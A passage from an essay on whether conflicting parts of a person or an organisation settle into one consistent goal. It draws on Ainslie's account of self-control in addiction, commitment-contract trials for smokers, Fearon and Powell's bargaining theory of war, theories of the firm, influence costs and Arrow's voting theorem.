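They usually write the weight on everything later as *β*, which is 0.5 here. Our smoker gives in whenever *β* is below 0.6, because 6 is then more than 10*β*. *Adherence to long-term prophylactic treatment* applies the same parameter to patients who begin a preventive treatment and abandon it early. The smaller *β* is, the further these patients depart from their plans.

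Impatience alone does not cause reversals. If she halved the value of an outcome for each day of delay, the cigarette would be worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.25 × 10 = 0.5 a day ahead, and at the moment of choice it would again be worth 1. She would plan to smoke and then do so, which may be unwise but involves no conflict between her earlier and later selves.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie (2013), in *Intertemporal Bargaining in Addiction*, argues that people inherited a different pattern from their animal ancestors, in which the value of a delayed reward is its immediate value divided by 1 + *k* × delay, where *k* measures impatience. With a *k* of 1 per day, a cigarette *t* days away is worth 6/(1 + *t*) − 10/(2 + *t*) to our smoker. That is about −0.33 a day ahead, 0 twelve hours ahead and 1 when she has the packet in front of her. On this account, her resolve fades gradually as the cigarette gets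 closer. The version with *β* puts the whole change at the last moment, but it is easier to calculate with.

If she faces the same choice today and tomorrow, today's self values the four possibilities as follows:

| Today | Tomorrow | Value to today's self |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | Refuse | 1 |
| Refuse | Refuse | 0 |
| Smoke | Smoke | −1 |
| Refuse | Smoke | −2 |

Whatever happens tomorrow, today's self gains 1 by smoking. Tomorrow's self will reason the same way, so she smokes on both days, which today's self likes less than refusing on both. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting but all of them do worse if everybody defects than if nobody does. The components therefore end up with a worse outcome, by their own standards, than they could have had, which gives them a reason to reach an agreement. But they can't meet to negotiate, and tomorrow's self can't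 punish today's self for cheating, because today's self will no longer exist.

### Today's choice as a precedent

In Ainslie's solution, she treats today's choice as a test case. If she expects to do tomorrow whatever she does today, only the table's second and third rows are open to her. Smoking is then worth 1 − 2 = −1, and she refuses. She still wants the cigarette, but she now weighs tomorrow's choice along with today's, so no separate faculty of willpower has to overrule her.

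She may have reason to refuse even if smoking today only makes smoking tomorrow more likely. If it raises the probability by *p*, smoking today is worth 1 − 2*p*, so she refuses when *p* is above one half. If it raises the probability by *p* on each of the next ten days, smoking today is worth 1 − 20*p*, and she refuses when *p* is above 0.05. A small effect on many later choices can therefore outweigh a strong craving.

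Her restraint can fail because she decides what counts as a precedent. If she can persuade herself that today is special because it is her birthday, *p* falls to zero and she can smoke without damaging her expectations. An excuse that works on her birthday may also work on a friend's birthday, and then after a hard day at work. According to Ainslie, people try out such excuses to see which are credible, often very quickly.

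This also suggests why a single lapse can end months of abstinence. The lapse is evidence about her later selves, and if it convinces her that she will smoke tomorrow anyway, she no longer gains anything by refusing today. In a 1977 experiment that Ainslie cites, alcoholic volunteers drank either an alcoholic punch or a placebo they could not tell apart from it. Believing that they had drunk alcohol made them crave more, but the alcohol itself did not. This is evidence against the common view that the drug causes the sudden loss of control.

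Ainslie compares an addict who has broken every resolution to a bankrupt. She still responds to incentives, but she cannot think of any promise to herself that she would believe. He thinks policymakers who rely on punishment wrongly assume she only needs an additional incentive. Alcoholics Anonymous and similar groups advise members to resolve on sobriety one day at a time, which in his view restarts the bargaining at a low level of trust. He does not claim that this proves the groups' methods work.

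Ainslie acknowledges that the experimental support is thin. Subjects who face a series of choices between a small early reward and a larger late one choose the late one more often when told that their present choice may predict the rest. Making the first choice binding for the whole series has a larger effect. Brain imaging has been less informative. Some studies found more activity in the lateral frontal cortex when people chose the later reward, but another experiment found this mostly in the people who wavered most. The activity may therefore reflect an effort to steady a preference more than the preference itself.

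When the bargain holds, her behaviour fits a single utility function. If each choice determines *N* later ones, smoking is worth 1 − 2*N*, and for any *N* of at least 1 she does what her earlier self planned. But each component keeps its old preferences and would still like an exception for itself, so she appears unified only as long as she believes in the rule.

### Putting money at stake

The economist Thomas Schelling described self-control as a contest in which the earlier self has the advantage of moving first. A smoker can take some control over her later self without bargaining, by throwing away her cigarettes, asking her friends not to give her any, or arranging to lose something if she smokes. Odysseus did the same when he had himself tied to the mast before his ship passed the sirens.

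Suppose the smoker signs a contract under which she loses 3 the next day if she smokes. When she is deciding whether to smoke, that loss counts half, so smoking is worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and she refuses. Judged from a day ahead, the contract has saved her 2. But sometimes the craving is stronger and the cigarette is worth 8. She then smokes anyway, since 8 − 5 − 1.5 is still above zero, and also loses the 3, which from a day ahead makes the outcome 1.5 worse than having no contract. So even if she foresees the conflict perfectly, signing is worthwhile only if the probability of a strong craving is below 4/7, or about 57%.

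Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested a contract of this kind with a bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. The bank's marketers recruited 2,000 smokers on the street and offered 781 of them, chosen at random, a savings account that paid no interest and allowed no withdrawals for six months. Account holders then took a urine test for nicotine and its by-product cotinine. The bank returned the deposits of those who passed and gave the rest to charity. Most of the offers included weekly visits from a deposit collector.

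Only 83 people, or 11%, signed. By the end they had deposited an average of about 550 pesos ($11), roughly a fifth of a month's income and as much as they would have spent on cigarettes in six months. Two thirds of them failed the test. Those who failed had deposited an average of 277 pesos, compared with 1,080 for those who passed, and most had stopped making deposits by the halfway point.

A smoker could pass the six-month test by abstaining for a few days, so the twelve-month test was more informative. The bank gave people a day or two's notice of it, and they had nothing at stake. Depending on how one counts people who missed the test, 9% to 15% of the control group passed, and smokers who had been offered the contract were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass. A third group received pictures of diseased lungs and similar warnings, which had no significant effect.

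The deposits probably do not explain all of this difference. In the largest round of recruitment, if we count everyone who missed the test as a smoker, 11.5% of those offered the contract passed at twelve months, against 8.5% of the control group. But 10.7% of the people who turned the contract down also passed, so about two thirds of the gap comes from people who never put any money at risk. Giné and colleagues suggest that the offer alone may make quitting seem more feasible, though a gap of this size in one round could also be chance. Two of the three economists disclosed ties to a company that provides commitment contracts online.

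### Why so few people sign

American smokers were also reluctant to risk their own money. *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation* (Halpern, French and colleagues, 2015) compared deposits with plain rewards. According to NEJM Journal Watch's summary, more than 2,500 smokers received either usual care or one of four programmes. One programme offered up to $800 for staying off cigarettes for six months. Another required a $150 deposit at the start, which participants could get back as part of an eventual $800. The other two were group versions, in which smokers collaborated for rewards or competed for deposits.

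Halpern and colleagues found that far more people accepted the rewards than the deposits, so the rewards led to more sustained abstinence among everyone offered them. Among the estimated 13.7% who would have accepted either kind of programme, deposits worked better. A programme's overall effect depends on both how many people join and what share of them succeed. If 14 out of 100 smokers accept a deposit contract and half of them quit, that makes seven ex-smokers. If 90 accept a reward, only 8% of them need to quit to match that.

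On its face, the deposit was a decent bet for most smokers. A smoker who joined would gain $650 by quitting and lose $150 by failing, so anyone who put their chance of success above 150/800, or about 19%, could expect to gain by joining. Those who declined may have rated their chances lower, lacked $150 to spare, distrusted the organisers, or minded a loss more than they valued an equal gain.

There is much more evidence for rewards than for deposits. *Vaping cessation interventions* cites a Cochrane review of 33 studies and about 21,600 people, which found high-certainty evidence that incentives increase long-term quitting. The protocol for a Dutch trial, *PERSonalised Incentives for Supporting Tobacco cessation (PERSIST) among healthcare employees*, gives a Cochrane estimate that incentives make people 1.49 times as likely to have quit after six or twelve months. In 2024, however, Kendzor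 and colleagues added incentives to counselling and medication for 320 smokers on low incomes or with little education, and found no significant difference after 26 weeks. Rewards also come from outside, so although they help the self who wants to quit, they reveal little about what that self would give up to win.

Drinkers can use a harsher restraint, disulfiram, which interferes with the breakdown of alcohol and makes anyone who drinks within days of taking it flushed and sick. Someone who takes a tablet in the morning therefore has a reason not to drink that evening. The next morning's self can skip the tablet, however, and many patients do, so some clinics ask a spouse or nurse to watch them take it. Trials in which patients know what they are taking have generally favoured disulfiram, while blinded trials have found little benefit. But blinded trials are a poor test of a deterrent, because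 patients on a placebo also have reason to fear that a drink will make them ill.

The Philippine survey suggests that the low take-up partly reflected smokers' optimism about quitting, so it is weak evidence that they felt little pressure to resolve their conflict. Only 18% of the people offered the contract wanted to stop at once, so for most of them the two selves were not yet in open dispute about that day's cigarettes. Yet 54% said they would quit within six months, which was far too optimistic judging by the control group. A smoker who expects to refuse cigarettes tomorrow anyway sees no reason to pay for restraint. The argument for a single utility function requires components that foresee the waste their conflict will cause, and many of these smokers did not foresee it.

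However, more than half said they tried to avoid situations that made them want to smoke. This is also a way to restrain a later self, but it requires little sacrifice and is easy to abandon. Those who did it were more likely to sign the contract, though the link weakened when Giné and colleagues controlled for other differences. So the pressure seems to be common but mild, and seldom strong enough to make people stake a fifth of a month's income.

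### Addiction without a divided self

In 1988 Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued that addicts might have one consistent utility function. Their central assumption, as *A quasi-hyperbolic discounting approach to smoking behavior* puts it, is that past consumption raises the value of consuming more now. A person may start smoking knowing this, and may later regret the outcome without having made any inconsistent choice.

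Suppose that smoking leaves an established smoker 1 unit a day worse off than if she had never started, and that withdrawal would leave her 30 units worse off. She values each day at 95% of the day before. Gaining 1 unit every day from tomorrow is worth 0.95/0.05 = 19 to her now, which is less than 30, so she keeps smoking. She can still truthfully say that she wishes she were a non-smoker. If a new tax raised her daily loss from smoking to 2 units, quitting would be worth 38 and she would stop abruptly. She would stop because she had recalculated as a single agent, without any component winning or losing.

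Becker and Murphy's account explains why addicts respond to prices and why some people quit overnight, but not why anybody would sign the Philippine contract. If the smoker they describe wants to quit, she can do so without risking a deposit, and if she doesn't, the deposit is only another cost. Giné and colleagues therefore treat demand for commitment as evidence of divided preferences. This evidence is imperfect, since one man told them he had joined partly to save for his wife's cancer medicine. The American deposits can't test for divided preferences because they came with a $650 reward, which would also have appealed to a smoker with consistent preferences.

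Rational addiction may still describe many of the 89% who declined, but it is a weaker account of how well people plan. *A quasi-hyperbolic discounting approach to smoking behavior* cites a study by Fehr and Zych in which addicts systematically consumed more than they would have under the best plan.

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson instead separate wanting from liking. In their account, repeated drug use makes the brain's dopamine system unusually sensitive to cues such as the smell of smoke, so a cue can trigger intense wanting for something that brings little pleasure. The 6 in our example would then measure how strongly she is drawn to the cigarette, while her enjoyment might be only 1. If so, no later self benefits from smoking, and a fair compromise between the two selves would give weight to an interest that nobody has. Removing the cues or treating the craving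 makes more sense than negotiating.

Ainslie accepts that heredity and past use can create cravings that a person can't control, but he denies that they bypass choice. He compares addiction to eczema, in which the itching is involuntary but the scratching does the damage. This seems right for many smokers, since the fear of losing a deposit kept some of them from smoking. But it doesn't settle how much satisfying the craving is worth to the smoker, because an incentive can restrain someone who wants a cigarette without liking it just as well as someone who both wants and likes it.

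Newall and Peacey (2026), in *It will be worth it, in the end*, offer an alternative to the view that people discount the future irrationally. They propose that people try to choose sensibly but have limited powers of reasoning, and they point to the complexity of everyday choices. If they are right, some apparent conflicts between selves are mistakes, and a person who understood the options better would not need to restrain a later self.

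### Whether a habit can be a party to a bargain

A person may also have components that exist at the same time. In *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, Kaj Sotala (2019) describes the mind as a collection of subagents that compete to control behaviour. One makes plans, while others, which he calls protectors, step in to prevent a repeat of something that once went badly. Habits compete too, so a bored person may reach for the phone before the part that would rather let the mind wander notices.

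Sotala draws on a theory about the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help to select actions. Different brain systems bid for or against an action, and the strongest bid suppresses the others. Since more important concerns get more weight, he thinks the result resembles an expected utility calculation. A mind would then be something like the two owners' machine, with its weighted sum. However, the weights depend on the circumstances. Under stress, for example, old habits tend to override deliberate plans, so a utility function that fits somebody's behaviour when they are calm might not fit it when they are stressed.

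One of Sotala's critics on LessWrong objects that calling such patterns agents explains nothing. People notice that they procrastinate, turn the verb into a noun, and then suppose that the noun has goals. The critic prefers to explain the behavior by learned rules, much as one would explain a cold room by the thermostat's wiring rather than by its desires. Putting off a task brings relief, which reinforces the delay, and the later consequences are too distant to have much effect.

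The critic also argued that a theory without agents is simpler. If a person has five defensive strategies and ten subjects that trigger them, a theory with one agent for each combination may need fifty agents, while a theory of strategies and triggers needs only fifteen items. Another participant replied that talking about agents can still be useful, because people who complain of a lazy part sometimes ask what that part might want and realise that they hate their job. The critic agreed that the metaphor may help people for a time, but held that it assumes the complexity it is supposed to explain.

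I think the objection is right about some components and wrong about others. A bargain only works with something that responds to what it will get in return. Tomorrow's smoker does, because she can understand a contract, weigh the loss and change her behaviour. The habit of picking up a phone responds to boredom and past rewards, but not to a promise about next week. Another part of the person may want to retrain the habit, and retraining can change it, but the two have not agreed to anything. The argument that conflict leads to a settlement therefore does not apply to habits of this kind, because only one side can bargain.

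### What a victory leaves behind

The planning self sometimes wins outright, and this can badly harm the rest of the person. Ainslie calls willpower a strong but somewhat rigid mechanism and has described compulsive behaviour as one of its side effects. If a person treats every choice as a test case, even a harmless exception looks dangerous. A dieter who fears that one biscuit will restart the habit may refuse it even when she is underweight. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole reached a similar conclusion with an economic model in which people forget their past motives and judge their willpower by what they did. Such people can adopt rules so strict that they lead to miserliness, workaholism or anorexia.

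These people may be so consistent that an outsider could predict their choices from one simple utility function, but that function would be a poor summary of what they care about. According to the earlier argument, both a settlement and a victory would reduce waste. A victory for the rule against eating ends the struggle over biscuits, but these people lose far more by it than they lost to the struggle.

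In other cases, the overruled part keeps resisting. Richard Ngo, who expects minds to resemble coalitions, describes people who tell themselves that they are worthless unless their careers succeed. He regards this as one emotional part threatening another. The threat may get the work done for a while, but the threatened part comes to associate work with coercion and flinches away from it. The quickest remedy is a bigger threat, and eventually any work triggers the flinch, which is how Ngo explains some cases of burnout. He accepts some self-coercion, but thinks people coerce themselves far more than they would anyone else because they can get away with it.

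Sotala gives the example of Eric, who learned as a child that disagreeing with people was unsafe. As an adult he agrees to everything, so a new protector keeps him away from people who might ask him for something. When that isn't enough, another makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse for not keeping his promises. Each protector deals with damage that the last one caused. The arrangement is stable, and in a sense it works, since people stop asking him for important things. But the three protectors leave the conflict between pleasing others and looking after himself unresolved.

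*From Rationality to Irrationality* (Gosselin, Lotz and Wambst, 2015) models such conflicts mathematically with three agents, called the conscious, the unconscious and the body. In one example, a student who is rested and fed feels sleepy or hungry whenever he starts to study, because his unconscious treats learning as harmful. When the unconscious has the strategic advantage, it gets its best outcome and the other two do worse than necessary. The unconscious can also hide the conflict by dulling physical needs, so that a person keeps up a frantic pace without noticing any strain until he breaks down. If the agents look only a short way ahead, each reacts by undoing what the others have just done, much as the two Alices do with their switch. The model shows that a component can be treated badly without any visible conflict, but it is not evidence that people have such an unconscious.

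Sotala also quotes Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who once kept himself awake at his desk by imagining that a rival was about to solve the problem he was working on. Minsky asked why the part of him that wanted to work had to provoke anger to defeat sleep, instead of simply switching sleep off. He answered that a species able to switch off hunger, pain or tiredness would soon die out. If he was right, evolution kept the components of the human mind from seizing control because each of them would be dangerous alone.

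External restraint can even weaken an addict's bargain with her later self. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, people who have lived under external constraints have less self-control afterwards. A smoker who refuses a cigarette to save her deposit learns little about what she will do when no money is at stake. One woman in the Philippine trial worked in a bar where customers and colleagues kept offering her cigarettes. She resisted while her savings were at risk, got her money back, and relapsed soon after the one-year mark. She was smoking about 20 a day when Giné and colleagues interviewed her. Another woman was still not smoking three years after signing her contract, and believed she would eventually have quit without it.

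The best way to tell unity from suppression is to remove the restraint and see whether the person still abstains. Of the 29 people who passed the test at six months, when their savings were at stake, 14 passed again at twelve months, when no money was at stake. Some of the other 15 may have stopped for only a few days before the first test to get their money back.

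## How organisations settle or fight out internal conflict

Two departments of a company sometimes fight for control even though, unlike a smoker's earlier and later selves, they can negotiate face to face. The political scientist James Fearon studied the same puzzle in wars between states. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) pointed out that war destroys lives and resources, so both sides would do better to agree on its likely result without fighting. To explain a fight, we therefore need to know what kept the two sides from agreeing, as well as what each hoped to win.

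Suppose two divisions of a company, A and B, contest a budget of 100. Either can start a fight, perhaps by campaigning for the board to put its own manager in charge of both. A would win with probability 0.6, the winner would take the whole budget, and each side would lose 10 in time and staff. Fighting is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting. The range is 20 wide because a fight would lose them 20 in total. The calculation assumes that both know the odds, can divide the budget as they like, and do not enjoy gambling for its own sake.

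### When the stronger side can't promise restraint

Now let the winner control four yearly budgets, or 400 in all. A is growing, and after the first year B's chance of winning will fall from 0.4 to 0.1. Fighting now is worth 0.4 × 400 − 10 = 150 to B and 0.6 × 400 − 10 = 230 to A. Both would prefer a deal that gave B 40 a year, which would leave B with 160 and A with 240.

But A would have no reason to keep this deal. In the second year, B could expect only 0.1 × 300 − 10 = 20 from fighting over the three remaining budgets, so A could offer it 20 in total for those years and B would have to accept. Even if A hands over the entire first budget, peace is worth at most 100 + 20 = 120 to B, so B fights at once. In Fearon's account of preventive war, too, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked and the two sides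 understand each other perfectly.

The figure of 120 assumes that A makes the later offers and cannot borrow. The first assumption matters little, because A could expect 0.9 × 300 − 10 = 260 from a fight in the second year. Even if B made the later offers, B could get no more than 40 from the last three budgets, for a total of 140. Borrowing matters more, because B would keep the peace if A could borrow a little over 30 against its later budgets and pay B more than 130 in the first year.

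Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general test for such cases. We compare how much the rising side's prospects in a fight will improve with what the two sides would save by staying at peace. A's prospects improve by 30, from 230 to 260, and peace saves only 20, so the bargain fails. A slower shift can leave room for one. Suppose B's chance fell by 0.1 each year instead of all at once. A could then keep the peace with these payments:

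| Year | B's chance of winning | Value to B of fighting that year | A's payment to B that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 150 | 70 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 80 | 50 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Each year, the remaining payments add up to what B could expect from fighting, so B gains nothing by starting a fight. B ends up as weak as before, but its loss in any one year is small enough for A to make up for it out of that year's budget.

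Powell finds the same mechanism in models of coups and civil wars, and in disputes over things that affect future power, such as strategic territory. If A asks for B's sales staff, for example, B has to consider how it would resist A's next demand without them.

The stronger side in a conflict may gain by giving up some of its power. Bank of America originally owned the Visa credit card system and licensed other banks to issue the cards. According to Hansmann's *Ownership and Organizational Form* (2006), these banks worried that Bank of America would exploit them, and their resistance limited Visa's growth. Bank of America eventually sold Visa to the banks that used it.

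Trust can also fail when power isn't shifting, if attacking first gives an advantage. Suppose that A would win a fight over a single budget with probability 0.75 if it struck first, but only 0.45 if B did. A then needs at least 65 to hold back and B needs at least 45, which together exceed the budget. Both would prefer a 60–40 split to an open fight at the original odds, but neither could trust the other to keep to it. Fearon doubted that this problem often causes wars by itself, though it leaves less room for a bargain. It seems to describe palace coups better, since they depend on surprise.

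### Bluffing, indivisible prizes and armed peace

The sides may also disagree about their strength. Suppose B has to make A a final offer for dividing a budget of 100, and a fight would cost each side 10. B thinks that A's chance of winning is probably 0.6, but that there is a one in four chance that it is 0.8. An offer of 70 would satisfy A in either case and leave B with 30. An offer of 50 would satisfy the weaker A and leave B with 50, but the stronger A would fight, and B would then expect only 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. On average the lower offer gives B 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 10 = 40, so B does better by making it and accepting a one in four risk of a fight.

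B can't learn A's strength by asking, because a weak A would also claim to be strong. Fearon argues that a state in A's position may have to take a real risk of war before anybody believes it. Powell thinks this uncertainty explains the start of a conflict better than its length, since after a few years of civil war both sides usually know each other's abilities well. Erik Gartzke objects in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so whether a particular war breaks out is partly a matter of chance.

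Some prizes, such as the post of chief executive, can't be divided. Fearon considered this a possible third cause of war, but a less convincing one because rivals can compensate each other, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell argues that the real obstacle is committing to the result. If A and B drew lots for the post at their odds of winning a fight, 0.6 and 0.4, each would have the same chance and save 10, so they fight only if they expect the loser to reject the result.

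Peace can even cost more than fighting. Suppose A and B must each spend 4 a year guarding against a takeover, and their chances of winning a fight stay at 0.6 and 0.4. Over four years, guarding costs them 32 in total, while a single fight would cost 20 and end the need for guards. Peace leaves them 368 to share, but their expected values from fighting are 230 and 150, or 380 in total, so no division of the 368 can give both of them as much as they expect from fighting. Powell describes this as a separate cause of war. It is also the strongest case for expecting one component to take over, because a promise about dividing the budget would help only if it also let them stop guarding it.

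All these calculations treat each side as a single decision maker. Powell notes that factions inside one side may also start a fight because they cannot commit to sharing its gains, even if two united sides would have stayed at peace.

### Companies that leave their goals in conflict

Richard Cyert and James March found that companies do not combine their departments' aims into one, even though headquarters can enforce many agreements that states could not trust each other to keep. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), they described a large firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and others, whose goals never become fully consistent. They wanted to understand how people in organisations actually make decisions, and thought economists had neglected the limits that institutions and human reasoning impose (Augier 2009, *Cyert, March and the Carnegie School*).

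A manufacturer's sales department may want fast delivery while its factory wants steady production. The company sets a target for each, such as 95% of orders delivered on time and costs below 100 a unit. When deliveries slip, managers approve overtime and rush orders. When costs rise above 100, they return to long production runs. Cyert and March called this the "quasi-resolution of conflict", and they called dealing with one target at a time "sequential attention to goals".

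These managers never have to decide how much a late delivery is worth. If the company meets both targets, they have no common view on whether to improve delivery further or cut costs. If it misses both, their choice may depend on which complaint arrived first. Their decisions therefore don't follow a fixed utility function over delivery and cost. The targets also change. A company that easily delivers 95% of its orders on time may start aiming for 97%. Spare money helps prevent conflict by letting the company satisfy several departments without choosing between them.

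Switching between goals can waste a lot of effort. AI Impacts imagines a company that goes through three chief executives with different values, expanding into textiles one week and cutting everything outside its main business the next. Cyert and March's firms waste less because they change course only when they miss a target, but some of their effort still cancels out. The evidence on how firms switch is limited. Hu (2012) noted in *A Behavioral Perspective on Attention Allocation Among Multiple Goals* that empirical studies had covered no more than two goals, and most companies have many more.

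### The price of having someone in charge

An executive with power over all departments could stop them from undoing each other's work, but the departments would then have a reason to lobby the executive. In a chapter of *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy*, edited by Alt and Shepsle (1990), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts call the resulting losses influence costs. These include the time people spend on lobbying, the bad decisions it leads to, and the drawbacks of any rules an organisation adopts to prevent it.

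Suppose an executive has a spare 20 to give to one of two divisions, and each manager can spend 4 in staff time on lobbying. If neither lobbies, or if both do, each has an even chance. If only one lobbies, that manager's chance rises to three quarters. A manager who lobbies alone expects 0.75 × 20 − 4 = 11, compared with 10 if neither lobbies. If both lobby, each expects 6, but a manager who stayed silent while the other lobbied would expect only 5. So both lobby, wasting 8 between them. The executive could save this by dividing the 20 equally in advance, and should do so unless choosing the better project would add more than 8 to the money's value.

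Promising to ignore lobbying would not work, because executives depend on subordinates for information, and the people who know most about a decision are often the ones it affects. Even an honest executive has trouble keeping such a promise. Milgrom and Roberts imagine one who promises a promotion to the most productive worker but later would rather promote whoever is best qualified for the new job. The workers foresee this and spend time improving their credentials at the expense of their current work.

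Milgrom and Roberts's main example is Tenneco, which was America's largest conglomerate when it bought Houston Oil and Minerals in late 1980. Tenneco planned to run Houston as an independent subsidiary, but Houston usually gave its key people large bonuses, and a Tenneco executive insisted on a single pay standard for everyone. Within a year, Tenneco had lost 34% of Houston's managers, 25% of its exploration staff and 19% of its production staff, and could no longer run it as a separate unit. Milgrom and Roberts suspect that executives thought they could safely cut Houston's pay, or that employees elsewhere wanted the same bonuses. They are interpreting a single case, but it shows how the power to unify two groups can destroy what made one of them valuable.

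Organisations often respond by limiting what their leaders can decide. In *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities and Efficient Organization Design*, Milgrom recommends this especially for decisions that greatly affect who gets what but otherwise matter little to the organisation. Some universities make each school live on its own income, so its professors gain less by lobbying the central administration for what another school has. In *An Influence-cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries*, Michael Powell similarly finds that rigid practices which look inefficient can be the best response to lobbying. A company can also sell a division. In *Organizational Prospects, Influence Costs, and Ownership Changes*, Meyer, Milgrom and Roberts (1992) argue that the prospect of layoffs increases lobbying in companies with several units, which helps to explain why they tend to sell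 the ones that perform badly. These remedies reduce waste by keeping the components further apart, whereas according to the argument for a single utility function, the pressure to reduce waste should bring them together.

Headquarters may also have to pay for cooperation. *The Cost of Diversity* (Rajan, Servaes and Zingales, 2000) models power struggles between the divisions of a company. An NBER summary of an earlier version, *The Diversification Discount and Inefficient Investment* (1998), gives the example of Gucci handbags and Gucci perfume. Both benefit from the brand's reputation, but either manager could raise their division's profits by lowering quality. This is more tempting when the divisions' resources or opportunities differ widely. Headquarters can reduce the temptation by moving money from the division with better opportunities to the other.

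Suppose a company has 20 to invest, which would earn 30 in the perfume division but only 22 in handbags. Giving it to handbags costs the company 8, but this is still the right choice if it prevents the handbag manager from doing 15 of damage to the brand. A company that really had one goal would earn the extra 8 and avoid the damage too.

Rajan and colleagues tested their model on 108,050 yearly records of business segments from 1979 to 1993. Diversified companies were worth on average 9.6% less than comparison companies with a single line of business, though some were worth more. The more the divisions' opportunities varied, the lower the company's value tended to be. Internal conflict may not be the whole reason. In 2000, Judith Chevalier found similar investment patterns in companies before they merged, when neither could have been subsidising the other.

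The chief executive's preferences alone probably can't explain such subsidies. In *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein point out that chief executives would have to get consistently more private benefit from weak divisions than from strong ones, which seems unlikely. In their model, division managers instead lobby wastefully to increase their own bargaining power.

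### Choosing owners who already agree

A company can avoid some of these struggles by having owners who want similar things. Hansmann defines owners as the people who have the right to control a firm and keep its profits. They nearly always do business with the firm already, for example as investors, workers, customers or suppliers. He argues that ownership tends to go to whichever group keeps total costs lowest. That total is the owning group's cost of ownership, including the cost of making decisions together, plus every group's cost of dealing with the firm by contract.

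Suppose a firm's workers would lose 12 a year to disagreements and other costs if they owned it, and investors would lose 6 if they did. Contracts would cost a total of 5 if the workers owned the firm and 8 if the investors did. Investor ownership is then cheaper, at 14 compared with 17. But if the workers all did similar jobs and lost only 6 as owners, worker ownership would be cheaper, at 11.

Even people in the same position can disagree. A review of Hansmann's book *The Ownership of Enterprise* notes that older workers may want a safer policy than younger ones. Investors agree more easily because most of them want higher returns. This helps explain why investors own so many large companies, and why worker ownership is more common where the owners do similar work, as in law firms. Law firms are weak evidence, however, because legal and professional rules have largely prevented American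 lawyers from practising in firms with other kinds of owners. If Hansmann is right, many firms get something close to a single goal by giving control to people who already share one, without combining different goals.

### Votes that go round in circles

Owners who disagree usually vote. Suppose five members of a housing cooperative want to spend 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 on repairs, and each prefers amounts closer to his or her own figure. A majority prefers 3 to any other amount. The average is 6, but the vote does not measure how much more the fifth member wants to spend. *The ownership of firms* (2018) summarises Hansmann's argument that majority rule tends to favour the median member, while efficiency generally depends on the average one.

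The cooperative's votes are at least consistent. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority votes are always consistent when the number of voters is odd, the options lie along a line and every voter prefers those nearer to a favourite point. Many choices do not fit on a line. Suppose three directors must decide whether to expand a factory, keep it as it is or sell it. The first ranks the options expand, keep, sell; the second ranks them keep, sell, expand; and the third ranks them sell, expand, keep. Expanding then beats keeping, keeping beats selling, and selling beats expanding, which is the same kind of circle as with the apple, the pear and the quince.

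If the board takes two votes, the order decides the result:

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep or sell | Keep | Keep or expand | Expand |
| Expand or keep | Expand | Expand or sell | Sell |
| Expand or sell | Sell | Sell or keep | Keep |

The chair can therefore get any of the three results by saving the desired option for the second vote. Directors who foresee this may change their votes. In the first row, the second director can prevent the expansion by voting to sell in the first round, because selling will then beat expanding in the second. When directors vote with such foresight, the three orders lead to selling, keeping and expanding respectively, so a chair who anticipates their votes can still choose the outcome. An outsider who saw only the decision might wrongly conclude that the board had a clear goal.

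In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem goes well beyond majority voting. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, and that each voter can rank the options in any order, with ties allowed. We want a rule that turns every possible combination of these rankings into a complete and transitive ranking for the group. Arrow imposed two further conditions:

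1. If every voter strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
2. The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how the voters rank those two.

By Arrow's theorem, any rule that meets all these requirements has a dictator, a voter whose strict preferences always become the group's. Majority voting has no dictator and meets both numbered conditions, but it can produce a circle instead of a ranking. Harsanyi's weighted sum doesn't contradict the theorem, because it also uses the strength of people's preferences, as revealed by their choices between gambles.

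The theorem does not prove that every group will vote in circles. Clear examples in real elections are fairly uncommon, and people with similar aims are less likely to produce them. But when a group does vote in circles, only an arbitrary rule or a powerful chair may be able to end the voting.

### How far a ruler can impose one goal

Giving one person the final say may not solve this problem. Unlike Arrow's dictator, who is only a voter whose ranking always prevails, real rulers need other people to carry out their decisions. *The Internal Governance of Firms* (Acharya, Myers and Rajan, 2011) models companies in which how subordinates are likely to react limits how far top managers can serve themselves. This can protect much of a firm's value even when outside investors have little control.

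Political rulers depend on supporters too, as Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues argued in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). Suppose a ruler has revenue of 100 and needs the support of three of the country's five generals, each of whom could get 15 by joining a rival. The ruler must spend at least 45 to keep three of them loyal. If the rival raises the offer to 25, that minimum rises to 75, so the country's spending changes even though the ruler's goals have not. As with the married couples, each supporter's payment depends on their fallback.

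A ruler who is becoming stronger can't credibly promise to keep sharing power with supporters, so they may have to act while they still can. The political scientist Milan Svolik found that regime insiders removed about two thirds of the authoritarian leaders who lost office by unconstitutional means in the decades after the Second World War. Rulers who survive and remove their rivals come closer to imposing a single goal, but they still depend on what their officials tell them, and their successors may want something else.

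### Why constitutions keep power divided

Many constitutions are designed to prevent anyone from gaining this much control. In 1788, James Madison defended the proposed American constitution by arguing that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". Congress, the president and the courts would each have some means of resisting the others. Such a system can leave a bad law in place because its members can't agree on a better one, much as John and David can get stuck with a mushroom pizza.

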